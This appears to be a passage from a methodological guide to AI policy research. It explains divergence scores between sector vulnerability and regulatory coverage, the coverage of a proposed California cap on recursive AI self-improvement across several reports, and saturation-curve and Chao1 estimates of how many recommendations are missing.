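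The second version of the score includes depth. It replaces s with √(s × D′), where D′ = 0.1 + 0.9D. Among documents that mention both the risk and the sector, D is the share that cover the sector well. The 0.1 prevents coverage from falling to zero when every mention is brief. If D were 0.25 for finance and fraud (an invented figure), D′ would be 0.325, coverage would be √(0.20 × 0.325), or about 0.25, and the divergence would be about 0.75. Adding depth makes the gap look slightly smaller, even though only a quarter of those documents go into detail. This happens whenever D′ is larger than s, so the two scores are hard to compare directly.

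On this second score, finance and healthcare had the largest divergences. The rankings changed little when the team replaced 0.1 with 0.05 or left out AI welfare, the risk that no document mentioned.

### What a large divergence means

Hung and colleagues warn that divergence scores can only rank sectors, because vulnerability ratings and shares of documents are not on a common scale. A divergence of 0.80 therefore does not mean that 80% of the necessary rules are missing. If the experts rate a sector at 5, its divergence reaches zero only when every document on the risk mentions that sector. No sensible government would aim for this, so the way the score is calculated makes most divergences positive.

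The choice of documents is an even bigger problem for finance and healthcare. AGORA generally excludes laws that apply to AI without being about AI, and both sectors have many such laws. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud still has to follow banking law. Hung and colleagues think AI could create risks that general regulation handles badly, such as opaque decisions, but their data cannot show how much of the divergence existing law already covers.

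The counts also weigh a narrow document the same as a major executive order, and a proposal the same as a law. Depth reflects how much detail a document contains, not whether its measures would work. The collection excludes state laws, including California's, and may lack classified national security documents.

Given these limits, the study is useful as a list of places to look, and it is presented as one. Multi-agent risk seems the strongest candidate for a real gap. Experts agreed that several sectors are highly vulnerable to it, but almost no federal document mentions it, and it is hard to think of an older law that would cover it. The documents and the survey also predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents attacked outside organisations.

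The formula would not work for the late-2026 advisory reports, because there are only four and each would change a share by 25 percentage points. The study's distinction between a brief mention and an explicit measure is still useful.

### A worked example on AI that develops AI

Before searching other reports for California's cap, the coder has to establish what it covers. The Governor of California's release describes a power to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. Wiblin instead describes a cap on computing power. A company whose staff approved every step might avoid the first cap but not the second. Either version would give the state the power to set a limit, but the state might never use that power.

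Wiblin defends the cap by arguing that progress could become 2 to 20 times as fast once AI systems do nearly all the work of developing their successors. He says this might begin as early as summer 2027. The British government's AI Security Institute is "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

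Wiblin supports the plan but identifies practical problems. Companies could relabel AI research unless the law defines it carefully, and they might challenge the rules in court. A California law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, which would be too late on his timetable. The legislature could avoid the delay with a two-thirds majority, or shorten it by passing the law in a special session.

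The coder should search for several terms, because "recursive self-improvement", "automated AI R&D" and "AI to design AI" can all refer to the same activity. The table gives the closest passage in each report and the most likely reason for the omission if the full text does not mention a cap.

| Report | Closest known passage | Mentions a cap? | Likely reason if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK business committee | Controls on training and internal deployment, from page 13; power to stop, from page 17 | Not checked | Overlooked, or thought unnecessary beside a power to pause training |
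| Australian committee | Active risk monitoring by frontier laboratories | Not checked | Unexplained |
| EU advisers | Enforcement of the EU AI Act | Not checked | Possibly covered in part by law |
| UK human rights committee | Ban on developing superintelligence that risks very serious harm | Not checked | Mandate, or thought unnecessary beside the ban |
| UN panel | None; it announced no recommendations | No recommendation announced | Outside the mandate |

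The UN panel is the easiest to classify because of its mandate, though it could still discuss the risk as a finding.

A narrow mandate would not explain well the gap in the recommendations of Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, because its long-term inquiry into AI adoption, safety and governance is broad enough to include automated research. The committee proposes a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training. That power might stop a dangerous project run by AI, but it would not limit how much computing power a company gave to such projects in normal times. It therefore overlaps with the Californian power but only partly fills the gap.

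Timing may matter too. The committee ordered its report to be printed on 10 November. Ten days later, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) wrote in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that OpenAI had published new evidence that week of AI speeding up AI research. The committee finished before this evidence appeared, so it would be harsh to say it overlooked the evidence.

For Australia, one possible explanation is that most frontier research takes place overseas. But Piper Alderman reports that the committee suggested a way for laboratories training models offshore to meet its evaluation requirements, so it did make proposals about overseas laboratories. The reason should stay "unexplained" until someone has read the full report and the evidence submitted to the inquiry.

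The Joint Committee on Human Rights has a narrower remit, but its proposed ban on some forms of superintelligence shows that it was willing to consider extreme risks. That ban could make a cap on one route to superintelligence seem unnecessary. The coder should look first at the committee's discussion of design and development, which starts on page 39.

Existing law fills only part of the gap. California's SB 53 covers developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, and exempts the reports they send the state from public records requests. The law may give officials some warning about automated research, but it does not let them limit that research.

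Several documents outside the collection address the same risk without proposing a cap. IFP recommends that companies share information about the automation of AI research and that Congress legislate for transparency about how they manage the risks. A revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, according to Hashim and colleagues. The British Prime Minister warned MPs that AI might develop itself with little or no human involvement, but his four proposed safeguards did not include a cap. None of these counts as support for California's proposal, but they suggest that many people have noticed the risk and that what is missing is mainly action.

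### Whether more reports would add new recommendations

A *saturation curve* plots the number of distinct recommendations in a collection against the number of reports. If the curve has flattened, another similar report will probably add few new recommendations. The table of measures from the previous section, with 13 rows and four report families, is small enough to use as a worked example.

| Order in which the reports are added | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
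|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, California, Australia, EU | 10 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| EU, Australia, California, UK | 1 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| Average of all 24 possible orders | 6.0 | 9.7 | 11.8 | 13.0 |

The collection looks complete in the first order and far from complete in the second. The average across orders is more reliable. It is 1.25 new measures for the fourth report, so a fifth would probably add about one.

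The *Chao1* estimate, which the statistician Anne Chao introduced in 1984 and ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen, gives a rough minimum for the total:

Estimated total = S + f1²/(2·f2)

S is the number of distinct recommendations found so far, f1 is the number that appear in exactly one report family, and f2 is the number that appear in exactly two. If many recommendations appear in only one family and few appear in two, many others probably have not appeared at all.

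In the table of measures, S is 13. Five measures have one supporter and five have two, so the estimate is 13 + 25/10 = 15.5, which suggests that at least two or three measures are missing. Chao2, a related formula for collections that record only presence or absence, multiplies the added part by (m − 1)/m, where m is the number of report families. With four families, the estimate is 14.9. If f2 is zero, the original formula fails, and a common replacement for the added part is f1(f1 − 1)/(2(f2 + 1)).

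These figures are only an illustration, because so much of the table is still unchecked. Small changes also have a large effect.

| Version of the table | S | f1 | f2 | Chao1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 13 | 5 | 5 | 15.5 |
| Extra rows for a 48-hour deadline and for near misses | 15 | 7 | 5 | 19.9 |
| A fifth report copies only California's cap | 13 | 4 | 6 | 14.3 |
| A fifth report copies all eight Californian measures | 13 | 4 | 2 | 17.0 |

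The last two rows show why dependence between reports makes the estimate less reliable. In both, the fifth report contains no new thinking, yet the estimate falls in one and rises in the other. The formula treats each repetition as a separate discovery, even when a recommendation was copied. Combining closely related reports into one family and recalculating the estimate can reduce the problem.

Omissions that the reports share are harder to correct. If every committee hears from the same companies and responds to the same incidents, they may all miss the same measure. The curve will then flatten and the estimate will look reassuring, because both depend only on what the reports contain. A report from a parliament that heard different witnesses, preferably in a country with a different legal system, is a better test than another similar report. If it adds no new measures, the synthesist has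 a much better reason to stop searching.
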